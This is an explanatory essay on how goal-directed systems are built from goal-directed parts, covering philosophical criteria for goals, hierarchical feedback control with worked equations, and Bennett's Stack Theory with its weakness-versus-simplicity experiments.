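# Goal-directed behaviour across levels: how higher-level agency arises from goal-directed parts

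## What does it mean for goals to be stacked in levels?

Many things that pursue goals consist of smaller things that pursue goals of their own. A living cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow bounds. Together with other cells it makes up an animal, and the animal looks for food and mates, which no cell does. A firm tries to make a profit through employees who are mostly trying to earn a living. An autopilot holds a plane's course by sending targets to smaller controllers, each of which moves one surface of the wing or tail. Biologists, economists, control engineers and computer scientists all describe such arrangements, in different vocabularies. They share the question of whether the larger thing has goals in the same sense as its parts and, if so, where those goals come from.

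### Goal-directed behaviour

Some definitions of a goal require a mind that pictures it. Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead for signs of goal-directedness that an observer could find in behaviour alone. Two of these signs, persistence and plasticity, are still in use. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define persistence as returning to a path towards the goal after a deviation, and plasticity as finding such a path from many starting points.

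A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a room to that temperature whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 17, and if an open window cools the room, the heating comes on and warms it again. A hungry rat has both abilities to a greater degree. It finds the food from any corner of a maze, and if someone blocks one corridor, it tries another. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* gives the contrasting example of a leaf in the wind, which goes wherever the wind blows.

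A marble in a bowl is harder to classify. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push, so by these two marks it should count as goal-directed, but Nagel thought it should not. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at 90 per cent by internal adjustments, whereas the marble adjusts nothing. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel therefore added a condition, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. Babcock and McShea count the marble as a minimal case and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, observe that philosophers have never agreed on necessary and sufficient conditions. They propose postponing the search for them and studying the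 phenomenon empirically in the meantime.

A goal is also different from a function. A stag's antlers have a function, but they do not do anything by themselves, so it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that keep the light around them roughly constant by moving up and down through the day. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they respond to light, but natural selection probably favoured something correlated with light, such as escape from predators.

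### The intentional stance

If a thermostat has a goal, then very simple things can have goals, and "agent" usually means something more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. To take the intentional stance towards a thing is to assume that it has beliefs and desires and will do whatever, given those beliefs, serves those desires. Nobody can work out a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by looking for the best move. For Dennett, anything we can reliably predict in this way is an agent, and there is no deeper fact about whether it is one. The stance adds little for a thermostat, because "it switches on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything it does.

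One can take the stance at several levels at once, and success at one level doesn't undermine success at another. The easiest way to predict a firm's prices may be to treat the firm as a single actor that wants profit, while the easiest way to predict whether its sales manager resigns is to treat the manager as a separate actor.

The resulting boundaries are loose. Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies agency and artificial intelligence at Charles University in Prague. In the discussion under the group's founding announcement, he called a part of a mind "agenty" if the intentional stance describes it well, and accepted that such parts have fluid edges. Another commenter pointed out that one can regard a three-layer neural network as one agent or as three that pass messages to each other, and that its training runs identically either way. The intentional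 stance still gives a reason to prefer one count. If each layer has specialised in a different task, a description with three sets of aims may predict the network better than a description with one.

Even if assigning a goal to a system predicts its behaviour well, the system may not really have that goal. Okasha notes that evolutionary biologists say female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. This explanation could be literally true, a human habit of thought projected onto the rat, or a useful fiction. The same doubt applies to the goals of a cell or a firm.

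### A higher level as something the lower level does

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) describes a higher level of abstraction as the behaviour of the levels below it. On this view, a heart is something that cells do, a human is something that organs do, and language is something that humans do.

On this view, nothing new is added when cells form a heart, and "heart" is a label for how the cells behave together. The number of levels isn't fixed by nature either. Bennett accepts describing a human as what organs do or directly as what cells do, with the organs as "a sort of middle management layer".

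A "level of abstraction", a term from computing, is a way of describing a system that keeps some distinctions and drops others. *Layered Monoidal Theories* (2025) gives the example of chemistry, which has a vocabulary for interactions between molecules, while the language of particle physics cannot express anything so complex. Because a higher level leaves out detail, many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. For example, a person saying "two" and a screen displaying it produce the same result at the higher level, although the energy and materials involved have little in common.

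*Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) concludes from this that function and agency, which are plain at the higher levels, cannot be discerned among the molecules. This is compatible with Bennett's formula, even though it sounds like a rejection of it, because the molecules can produce all of the behaviour while someone who inspects them one at a time finds no trace of the goal.

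### Composition, realisation and command

People use "higher" and "lower" for at least three relations, and arguments about goals go astray when they slide from one to another.

Composition is the relation between a whole and its parts. Cells make up an organ, soldiers make up a squad, and squads make up a platoon. The higher-level thing contains the lower-level things and is bigger than any of them.

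Realisation is the relation between a pattern of behaviour and whatever carries it out, such as a program and the processor that runs it. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) describes a computer as a tower of virtual machines, each with its own language. Electronic gates are at the bottom, followed by machine language, assembly language, a programming language such as Java or Python, and finally the word processor or browser that the user sees. The browser is neither larger than the chip nor composed of it in the way that a heart is composed of cells.

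Command is a relation between someone who sets a task and someone who carries it out. An officer commands a squad but is not made up of its members. *Practopoiesis* (2014) similarly distinguishes hierarchies of power from hierarchies of organisation. In a hierarchy of organisation, the higher component is the one that cannot operate without guidance from the lower. Genes therefore come below behaviour, regardless of who or what has the power to decide.

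All three relations can hold in one case. A platoon consists of soldiers, their movements realise its advance up a hill, and the lieutenant who commands it is one of its parts. "The goal of the higher level" might then mean the platoon's goal or the lieutenant's, and the two can differ. The lieutenant may want a medal while the platoon, judging by its behaviour, is trying to stay out of danger. The same ambiguity arises with a firm and its chief executive.

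Goals also stack inside a single agent, where one serves as a means to another. Kulveit gives an example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. He guesses that an evolutionarily old control system in the brain holds body temperature steady, and that a person then learns to expect to be wearing a jacket in cold weather. The expectation would then work much like a goal, leading the person to pick up the jacket on the way out, which serves the older goal of staying warm.

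### Level is not size, and spreading work is not delegating it

Level is distinct from size, though the two are easy to confuse because going down a level in an animal usually means going to smaller parts. In a computer, a Python program runs by way of a program written in C, which relies on assembly and machine code, and the same physical processor executes the code at every level. Conversely, as Bennett remarks, someone who programs fifty computers in C instead of one is working with more hardware at the same level.

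Distribution is how work spreads within a level, while delegation, in Bennett's usage, is about where in the stack adaptation and control are located. An engineer who divides a job among a thousand graphics processors has distributed the work without delegating any of it. A processor removed from the system does not go on pursuing the system's objective, or any other. Cells and tissues differ from processors because they are goal-directed at their own scale.

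Human institutions can distribute resources or work in the same way but delegate different amounts of control. Food stamps and a universal basic income might give the same people equal resources, but food stamps restrict what recipients can buy. A general can spread an operation over a hundred units and dictate each one's movements. Under mission command, a military doctrine that leaves decisions to the units closest to the situation, the same hundred units may depart from detailed orders to serve the intention behind them. Real economies fall somewhere between the extremes of central planning, where the population does the work but has no control, and complete decentralisation, where nobody coordinates anything.

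A system has goals at two levels only if its parts correct their own course towards a goal, as cells do. Having many active parts is not enough if those parts, like graphics processors, don't correct themselves in this way.

### Direction from above

Bennett builds upwards from the parts, while Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, starts with the larger structure that contains them. In their field theory, McShea and Gunnar Babcock propose that a goal-directed thing moves or changes inside a larger structure that directs it. McShea calls this upper direction.

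Sea turtles are the model case of goal-directed behaviour that depends on being inside something large. They use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. Because the field is everywhere, it can guide a turtle from wherever it starts (plasticity) and correct its course however far it strays (persistence). Dung beetles use the sky in a similar way. After making a ball of dung, a beetle has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball, without accidentally circling back. In experiments, beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines, while those with small shields over their heads to hide the sky became disoriented.

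Babcock and McShea look at three levels at a time: the goal-directed thing, the mechanisms inside it and the field around it. These roles are relative, so a cell that is part of a tissue's mechanism is also a field for the smaller bodies inside the cell. Field theory treats a ship and its captain together as the thing steered, and the magnetic field or satellite signal that the captain relies on as the thing that steers it. On this view, the ship is not a counterexample in which a part steers the whole.

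Part of the disagreement with Bennett disappears once we distinguish composition from containment. When Babcock and McShea place a field "above" something, they mean that the field surrounds it. They say themselves that what a field contains is not part of the field's mechanism, and beetles, for example, do not make up the Milky Way. The two pictures meet in an embryo, where chemical gradients guide the cells and the cells release many of the chemicals, so the accounts from below and from above each describe half of the same loop.

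The remaining dispute is about where the goal comes from, and field theory looks weaker here. A stone under the Milky Way does not move, and Babcock and McShea grant that a field is necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient. A more awkward problem for the theory is that the same stars would keep a beetle just as straight if it were heading towards the pile. The sky gives the beetle a bearing, but the beetle itself seems to determine that the bearing leads away from the pile.

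In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in an organism's work of keeping itself going. Pumping blood is the heart's proper function because the rest of the body depends on it for its own upkeep. Behavioural goals depend on one another in a similar way, nested as means and ends. Unlike a ball that sticks halfway down a bowl, an action can therefore fail by the organism's own standard.

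Babcock and McShea can reply because they count wants and intentions as fields, and they require a field to be external only to the thing it guides, not to the whole organism. This is consistent, but it makes their theory much less distinct from theories that locate goals inside the animal. It also adds wants and intentions to a list of fields that already includes satellite signals, political life and the clouds of mosquitoes that drive caribou across the Arctic. They admit that the concept of a field is permissive, but answer that the concept of a mechanism is at least as permissive.

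### Vertical and horizontal relations

Game theory, the mathematics of decision-makers whose choices affect each other, mostly studies agents at the same level, such as two firms in a market or two states in an arms race. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group calls these relations horizontal. It calls a relation vertical when one agent is composed of the others, as a company is of its employees or a social movement is of its followers.

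Vertical relations, between an agent and its parts, can take forms that have no obvious counterpart in horizontal relations, between agents at the same level. When a group turns its followers into cultists, it becomes more of an agent as they lose their own agency. A team can also compete with the company it belongs to for the loyalty of individual employees.

There are exact concepts of threat, defection and equilibrium for the horizontal case, but when the group announced its programme in 2022, it knew of nothing comparable for the vertical one. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, covers only the upward direction and takes the individuals as given. Models of a market and its traders cover both directions but allow too few kinds of interaction. Two later attempts to supply some of the missing mathematics are Bennett's Stack Theory,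 which describes each layer by the constraints it places on the next, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which uses causal models to study when several agents count as one.

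## How does one goal-seeking system carry out its goal through others?

An autopilot uses hierarchical control when it holds a plane's course by sending targets to smaller controllers. Engineers understand this mechanism better than any other way that a goal at one level can depend on goal-directed behaviour at a level below. The upper controller directs the lower ones but need not be made up of them.

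### A single feedback loop

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target and acts to shrink the difference. Engineers call the target the reference and the difference the error. A driver does this by eye when she keeps a car in the middle of its lane. If the car drifts left, she steers right until it is back in the middle, and she doesn't need to know whether wind or a sloping road pushed it.

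William Powers, a physicist and engineer by training, based his psychology on such loops. It is now known as perceptual control theory. In "Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism", a 1973 article reprinted in his collection *Living Control Systems* (1989), he argues that organisms control what they sense, not what they do. The driver's hands move differently with every gust, while the car's position in the lane barely changes. Someone who recorded only her hands would see them respond to the wind but miss that she was keeping the car's position steady.

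Powers also proposed a way to find that quantity. The experimenter guesses which quantity an organism is controlling, disturbs that quantity, and checks whether it changes less than physical forces alone would make it change. In his illustration, a sideways force of one kilogram should lift a soldier's hanging arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only one degree, the soldier is probably controlling its position.

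### Acting through another loop's target

Now someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The raised arm still resists a brief push from an experimenter. Over several seconds, however, the arm swings to follow the helicopter, and the loop that holds it in position does not resist this movement. Powers explains this with a higher loop that controls the angle between the arm and the line of sight. The higher loop changes the position that the lower loop holds and never drives the muscles directly.

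According to Powers, we explain why the soldier raises his arm by looking up a level, and how he raises it by looking down a level, towards loops in the spine that control the effort of whole muscles. He suspects that much of what looks like a long pursuit of a goal is a higher loop keeping the quantity it controls steady by changing the targets of the loops below it.

The simplest version has two loops and fits in two equations. Let x be the heat that a radiator gives to a room. The radiator's own controller moves x towards a target r. Sunlight supplies a further amount of heat, d, which is the disturbance. An upper controller measures the total, x + d, and compares it with the total that the occupants have asked for, g. It cannot touch the radiator's valve, so it can only change r:

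x′ = a(r − x)

r′ = b(g − x − d)

The prime marks a rate of change, and the positive numbers a and b set how quickly each loop corrects its error. Suppose g is 10 and d is 3. The upper loop stops changing r only when x is 7, and the lower loop stops changing x only when x equals r, so r and x both settle at 7, a value nobody gave to either controller. If a cloud then cuts the sunlight, d, to 1, both move to 9.

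Neither equation describes the whole task, because the lower one has no term for sunlight or for the total, and the upper one doesn't specify how to operate a radiator.

### Why the lower loop must be the faster one

Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = a(r′ − x′). Substituting the second equation for r′ leaves a single equation for the heat:

x″ + ax′ + abx = ab(g − d)

To see how x approaches its final value, we try solutions that change as e^(st), which requires s² + as + ab = 0 and therefore

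s = [−a ± √(a² − 4ab)] / 2

Because a and b are positive, x always ends up at g − d. If a is less than 4b, the number under the square root is negative, and x swings above and below its final value on the way. The pair settles without oscillation only if the lower loop corrects its errors at least four times as fast as the upper loop (a ≥ 4b).

Suppose that x and r both start at zero. If the two loops are equally fast, the heat rises to about 8.1 before it settles at 7. If the upper loop is four times as fast as the lower, the heat reaches about 10.1, because the upper loop keeps raising the target while the radiator is still catching up. If the lower loop is much faster, x stays nearly equal to r and the upper loop behaves almost as if it set the heat directly, so its designer can ignore how the radiator works. The factor of four is specific to these equations, and other loops would need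 a different ratio.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon describes a more general property of this kind. He calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are stronger than interactions between them. Over a short period each part then behaves almost independently, and over a long one it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others. The two loops fit this description when a is much larger than b. For a short while r is almost constant and the radiator settles as if it were alone, and over longer periods only the settled result affects the upper loop. Simon uses the word "hierarchy" for any system that divides into successive subsystems, whether or not one part gives orders to another.

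Simon also argued that such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by callers. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of those, so when interrupted he loses only the small assembly he is working on. With a one per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. A direct calculation gives roughly 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000, which still supports Simon's conclusion.

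A feedback loop that holds its own quantity steady is like one of Hora's sub-assemblies, because an engineer, or evolution, can add an upper loop to it without starting from scratch. The parable does not explain why the parts would pursue goals, since a sub-assembly only has to hold together.

### Overriding the lower layer, or rewarding it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks used layers differently in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). In his subsumption architecture, a higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output and substitute its own. The lower layers keep running when an engineer adds higher ones. Brooks ordered the layers by competence. The lowest keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the ones above make it explore and build a map. He envisaged a top layer that would reason about how objects behave.

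A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *behavior the control of perception* contrasts this with Powers's hierarchy. When a subsumption robot senses an obstacle, it suspends the code for walking forwards, whereas in Powers's scheme the higher loop depends on the lower one continuing to run. In the heating example, an upper layer of Brooks's kind would take over the valve and need its own way of running a radiator, but the lower layer could carry on if the upper one failed. This contrast is a little overstated for Brooks's actual robot, because its wandering layer reused the lower layer's calculation of how strongly nearby obstacles should repel it. According to another comment in the discussion, subsumption robots cope well with real surroundings but have proved hard to extend to logic and reasoning.

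In Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), the higher level also sets targets, but the lower level has to learn how to meet them through reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning from a numerical reward. In their maze, a top manager is responsible for the whole area, and managers below it for successively smaller blocks. A manager might order its sub-manager to reach the block to the north, and it rewards the sub-manager for arriving there, even if the move does not help the manager. The order initially has no meaning for the sub-manager, which learns from the rewards how to carry it out. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than an ordinary single-level learner and built a fuller map of it.

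Rewarding obedience this way lets a sub-manager learn its job before its manager has learned to give sensible orders, but the sub-manager will also carry out bad orders. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems where one language model hands subgoals to others. If the upper controller divides the problem badly, the hierarchy can efficiently carry out the wrong plan.

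### Dividing one problem into layers

In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) derive the layers from one large problem, whereas the layers so far were given in advance. Their approach has roots in work on internet congestion. In their example, a small wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of a square arena and then go to the top right corner, without leaving the arena or exceeding its speed limits. Solving all of this at once is usually too hard, so they write a copy of the robot's path for each layer. An exact solution would require all the copies to agree, but they drop most of that requirement and let each layer work on its own copy.

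The top layer divides the arena into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and picks a sequence of cells to visit. A planner below it computes a path through those cells using a simplified model that leaves out the direction the robot is facing. A fast feedback controller then steers the real robot along the path.

The division makes each problem manageable, but the solutions may not fit together. The top layer plans as if the robot could make any move between neighbouring cells, so the robot may not be able to follow the planned path exactly. Matni and colleagues therefore leave a margin. If the bottom layer can keep the robot within 0.05 units of the path, the planner keeps the path that far inside the limits.

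One of their theorems gives a condition under which such an arrangement is safe. The planner issues only velocities that would reduce h, the robot's margin from an obstacle, no faster than αh, so the robot must approach more slowly as it gets closer. The robot doesn't match the commanded velocity immediately, but its error shrinks at rate λ. If λ is greater than α, and the robot starts with enough margin for its initial error, it never hits the obstacle. The margin it needs is proportional to 1/(λ − α), so it needs a large margin when λ is only slightly greater than α.

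As in the radiator example, the lower layer must be fast relative to the layer above. Here, if it is too slow, the robot can collide with something. The proof assumes an accurate model of the robot and no random disturbances, but the method has worked on hardware, including a drone and a four-legged robot that received the same velocity commands. It also worked on a commercial robot arm flipping burgers. The engineers could not access the arm's built-in controllers, so they could control it only by sending it targets.

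A lower layer may also have limits that the layer above doesn't account for, which can cause a problem engineers call windup. Suppose the radiator can supply at most 5 units. With 3 units of sunlight, the total stays at 8, and the upper loop keeps raising r as long as the shortfall lasts. If the sunlight then increases to 8, the room is too hot, but the radiator stays fully on until r has come most of the way back down.

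In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025) pass the lower layer's limits up to the planner. For linear systems, they prove that the controlled system stays within a computable distance of the plan. In typical applications this distance is proportional to the largest command the planner may issue, so the lower layer follows small commands more precisely than large ones. They then tighten the planner's limits until the lower layer can stay within its own. They guarantee that limits on the motors hold at every fast step of the lower layer, but that limits on the robot's position hold only at the slower planning steps.

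Two newer papers extend this work. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) uses machine learning to find tracking controllers with certified error bounds for nonlinear systems. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026), the lower layer includes a filter called a reference governor, which can alter an unsafe target from the planner before the controller follows it.

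Layers are only useful if they differ. Matni and colleagues compare them to the stages of a long journey. Flying is fast but only reaches airports, walking is slow but reaches any door, and a trip that combines them with a bus is nearly as fast as flying and as accurate as walking. They prove a version of this for a deliberately simple optimisation problem with two tasks. If both tasks depend on one shared quantity, which one task needs at 0 and the other at 2, the best compromise is 1, and each task has a squared error of 1. In general, the loss is a quarter of the squared disagreement over whatever the tasks share, and it is zero if they share nothing.

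These results show when a given division is safe or useful, but not how many layers there should be or what information should pass between them. Matni and colleagues list both as open questions.

### Does human movement work this way?

There is good evidence that people control what they perceive in simple tasks. In 1978 Powers reported experiments in which people used a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor. The handle's movements closely mirrored the disturbance, even though people never saw the disturbance separately. This is hard to explain if each visible movement of the cursor triggers a response, but a feedback loop predicts it. The experiments do not test the hierarchy, because a single loop is enough to predict the result.

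Matni and colleagues describe a mountain-biking video game that provides evidence for more than one layer. Players steered along a winding trail while a motor jolted the steering wheel to imitate bumps. They faced the bumps alone, the bends alone, and then both. Their errors with both did not differ significantly from the sum of their errors in the two separate conditions, and correlated with that sum at 0.57. This is consistent with a slow visual layer that plans for the bends and a fast reflex layer that deals with the bumps. The support is only moderate, since a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

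The anatomy of the nerves fits the same division. The optic nerve has about a million thin, slow fibres, while the vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movement for a reflex that steadies the eyes, has about 20,000 thicker, faster ones. In the simplest case of Matni and colleagues' model, the worst error is T + 1/(2^R − 1), where T is the delay in time steps and R is the number of bits the nerve carries per step. Speed matters most for a bump, which arrives without warning. Because a bend is visible in advance, the delay term disappears and only the error due to limited precision remains, so many slow fibres are the better choice.

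In their model, the commands from both layers add up at the muscles, whereas in Powers's the higher loop acts only by changing the lower loop's target. The two accounts may differ only in description. If a reflex pushes with force k(r − x), adding a further push p has the same effect as raising the target r by p/k, so measuring the summed force cannot distinguish them.

Experiments on learning are harder for Powers's theory to explain. Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) had people reach for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hands off course. With practice, their paths became straight again. When the experimenters unexpectedly switched the force off, the participants' hands veered the opposite way, because they had learned to produce a counterforce without waiting for an error. Many researchers explain this with an internal model, a learned prediction of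 how the arm will respond to a command. A defender of Powers can reply that the higher loops had learned to send different targets, and Powers does allow learning to reorganise the hierarchy. However, the two-loop mechanism alone does not include such learning, and adding it makes the theory harder to distinguish from the internal-model explanation.

### Where the top goal comes from

In the radiator example, g was fixed at 10 from the start, and neither equation explains why. A third loop to set g would only add another target to explain. Powers saw this problem and wrote that the question of the ultimate source had "simply been pushed up a level".

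Powers himself suggested that the highest goals serve certain biologically important quantities, whose target values an organism inherits. When these quantities stray too far from their targets, the resulting error causes the whole hierarchy to reorganise. This is plausible for hunger and thirst, but Powers refuses to rule out any goal at this level, even self-actualisation, so we can infer little from his suggestion about which goals a person will have. He also attributes the inherited targets to evolution, which his theory does not cover.

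The engineering versions don't explain where the top-level goal comes from either. A designer tells Matni's robot to visit the circle and then the corner, and a designer decides what earns the top manager a reward in Dayan and Hinton's maze. Hierarchical control explains how lower levels carry out a goal that already exists at the top, so it can explain how cells build an organ of the right shape only if something in the tissue already holds that shape as a target.

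## How can a chain of goal-directed layers be written as mathematics?

The radiator equations describe how quickly each controller moves and towards what target. Stack Theory, which Michael Timothy Bennett developed at the Australian National University, describes each layer by what it rules out and omits speeds, so an upper layer can do only what the layer below leaves possible. In the 2024 versions of his paper on biological and artificial intelligence, Bennett called the process "multilayer causal learning" because he treated learning at every layer as a search for the cause of observed behaviour. The January 2026 version keeps the core definitions and restates the main theorem as the Law of the Stack. Under this law, the freedom that a layer retains limits what the layer above it can achieve.

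### What a layer can express

The definitions are easier to follow with an example, such as a cart on a short track with four positions.

A **state** is one complete way for the world to be, and only one state holds at a time. Here the states are the cart's positions: 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A **program** is any set of states, and it is true when the current state belongs to the set. The word is a little misleading because nothing has to run, so "condition" would work as well.

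A **vocabulary** is a finite selection of programs, the ones that a particular body can bring about or tell apart. Suppose the cart's vocabulary has three:

- a = {1, 2}, the left half of the track
- b = {2, 3}, the middle
- c = {3, 4}, the right half

A **statement** is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together, and its **truth set** is the set of states in which they are all true. For example, the statement ab is true only at position 2. No statement contains both a and c, because the cart cannot be in both halves at once.

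A **completion** of a statement keeps all of the statement's programs and may add others, so every statement is a completion of itself. The **weakness** of a statement is the number of completions it has, so a weak statement leaves a lot open.

| Statement | Truth set | Completions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1, 2, 3, 4 | all six statements | 6 |
| a | 1, 2 | a, ab | 2 |
| b | 2, 3 | b, ab, bc | 3 |
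| c | 3, 4 | c, bc | 2 |
| ab | 2 | ab | 1 |
| bc | 3 | bc | 1 |

In Bennett's usage, a person who raises an arm expresses a statement, which constrains what the body can do next because any later movement has to start from a raised arm. The statements here are of this kind, rather than sentences about the cart.

### Tasks and correct policies

A **task** consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them, and each output is a completion of an input. A **policy** is a statement used as a constraint on what the system may do. It is correct if, out of all the completions of the inputs, it leaves exactly the correct outputs. If I is the set of inputs, O the set of correct outputs, π the policy, and Ext stands for "all the completions of", the condition is

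Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O

Suppose the input is a and the correct output is ab, meaning that when the cart is in the left half it should be at position 2. The completions of a are a and ab, so a correct policy must exclude a and keep ab. Policies b ("stay in the middle") and ab ("stay at position 2") both do this. The empty policy and policy a keep both completions, while c and bc exclude both.

The **utility** of a task is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2. Utility measures how much room a system can keep for other things while still doing the task.

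### From one layer to the next

The **abstractor** turns a policy into the vocabulary of the next layer. It takes every completion of the policy and makes each one's truth set into a program. If T(o) is the truth set of a completion o, then

next vocabulary = { T(o) : o ∈ Ext(π) }

Policy b has the completions b, ab and bc, so the next layer gets three programs, {2, 3}, {2} and {3}, which combine into six statements. Policy ab has only itself as a completion, so the next layer gets the single program {2} and two statements, one of them empty. Both policies do the lower task perfectly, but an upper layer built on ab can never use position 3.

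A **multilayer architecture** repeats this step. Each layer's task becomes definite once the layer has a vocabulary. The layer adopts a correct policy, and the abstractor turns this policy into a new vocabulary for the next layer. Suppose that policy b holds at the bottom and that the second layer's task is to choose position 2 whenever the cart is in the middle. The weakest correct policy is {2}. Its two completions, {2} alone and {2} together with {2, 3}, are true in the same state, so the third layer gets only one program.

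The tasks become stricter towards the top, because anything that happens at an upper layer must already be correct below. If some layer has no correct policy, the architecture is over-constrained, a condition Bennett compares to cancer.

He also proves that every upper-layer statement has a lower-layer translation with the same truth set. In the example, the second layer's {3} becomes bc in the first. This makes more precise his claim that a heart is something cells do. Every truth about the upper layer has an equivalent at the bottom, and the upper layer has only lost some distinctions, such as the one between positions 1 and 4.

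### A policy as the cause of a history

Bennett's causal reading starts with an observer who has a record of inputs and outputs and wants to know which policy produced it. Suppose the record shows that the cart was at position 2 whenever it was in the left half. Policies b and ab both fit this record, but they differ on the right half, where b allows position 3 and ab allows nothing. The observer therefore needs another reason to prefer one of them.

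A common way to learn causes is to start with a list of variables, such as smoking and lung disease, and work out which affect which. Bennett instead takes the causal relation as given (a policy produces outputs from inputs) and has the system learn the variables. This suits a cell, which starts with no such list. Bennett says the cell needs only to be attracted to some physical states and repelled by others.

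"Cause" has a weak meaning here, because a policy that fits a record may not be the one that produced it, and the record alone does not show what would happen if someone changed the policy.

### Weakness or simplicity?

Occam's razor suggests choosing the simplest policy that fits. The principle of minimum description length, a common way to make this exact, prefers the shortest policy. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing the weakest instead. His version of the razor is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

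A claim's length doesn't determine how weak it is. "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything. "The lawyer was paid at least $5" and "the lawyer was paid at least $6" are equally long, but the first is weaker.

In the cart example the two criteria agree, since b is both shorter and weaker than ab. They always agree when one policy contains the other, because each added program makes a policy longer and can only remove completions. The criteria can conflict when neither policy contains the other. In one of Bennett's examples, two policies are both correct for the known task. The one containing only program z is compatible with two of the six possible outputs, while the longer one, containing j and k, is weaker because it is compatible with four.

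Logicians had already used a similar preference. *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC*, on finding explanations for observations in a formal logic, requires hypotheses to be "semantically minimal". Its long version (2018) gives an example in which every A is a B and every B is a C. To explain why something is a C, the method ranks "it is a B" above "it is an A", because being an A implies being a B and assumes more. This comparison works only if one hypothesis implies the other, whereas counting completions ranks any two hypotheses.

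The argument for weakness is about tasks that grow. A learner knows a small task, which Bennett calls the child, and wants a policy that will also be correct for a larger task containing it, the parent. In the 2023 proof all tasks are equally likely, and the chance that a policy generalises is

2^(new outputs the policy permits) / 2^(all new outputs)

The cart has four new outputs, the four statements that are not completions of a. Policy b permits two of them (b and bc) and ab permits none, so the formula gives b a chance of 1/4 and ab a chance of 1/16.

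This count treats a policy as successful if it permits everything the parent task requires, but by the definition above a correct policy must also exclude everything incorrect. Suppose the parent task adds the input c. If the cart should then be at position 3, b is correct and ab is not. The reverse holds if the cart should never be in the right half. Once the inputs are fixed, each policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs. Under the strict definition, weak and strong policies are therefore correct for equally many tasks, so a uniform distribution over tasks gives no reason to prefer either.

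The case for weakness, which Bennett now calls "freedom", is much stronger if the future brings demands, meaning outputs that the system must still be able to produce. Bennett wrote in 2024 that newer proofs address shortcomings in the 2023 ones. In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) explicitly assumes independent future demands and proves that a policy's compatibility with them is proportional to how much it leaves open on unseen inputs. The assumption of future demands is reasonable for an animal that may have to eat unfamiliar food, but less so where a wrong output does as much harm as a missing one.

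Weakness is also linked to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to avoid surprising states. Bennett shows that if an organism treats all the futures in which it survives as equally good, keeping as many of them open as possible is the same as minimising free energy. If there are eight such futures, a policy that keeps four open has a free energy of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and a policy that keeps two open has 2 bits. The equivalence depends on equal preferences, but a hungry rat presumably prefers some of the futures in which it survives to others.

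### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which gives 16 correct strings per operation. Bennett gave a program some of these strings as examples, and it found a weakest policy and a shortest policy that fitted them. It then had to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. A policy counted as generalising only if it recovered exactly the correct set. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives the share of trials in which each kind of policy generalised.

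| Examples seen, out of 16 | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest policies generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest, or at 110 to 500 per cent of their rate. In later papers, Bennett misstates this as winning *by* 110 to 500 per cent, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times as often. The factor of five is the least certain figure, because it compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent, or about 13 successes with 3. For addition with six examples there was no clear difference. In the other four comparisons, the weakest policies did two to three times as well.

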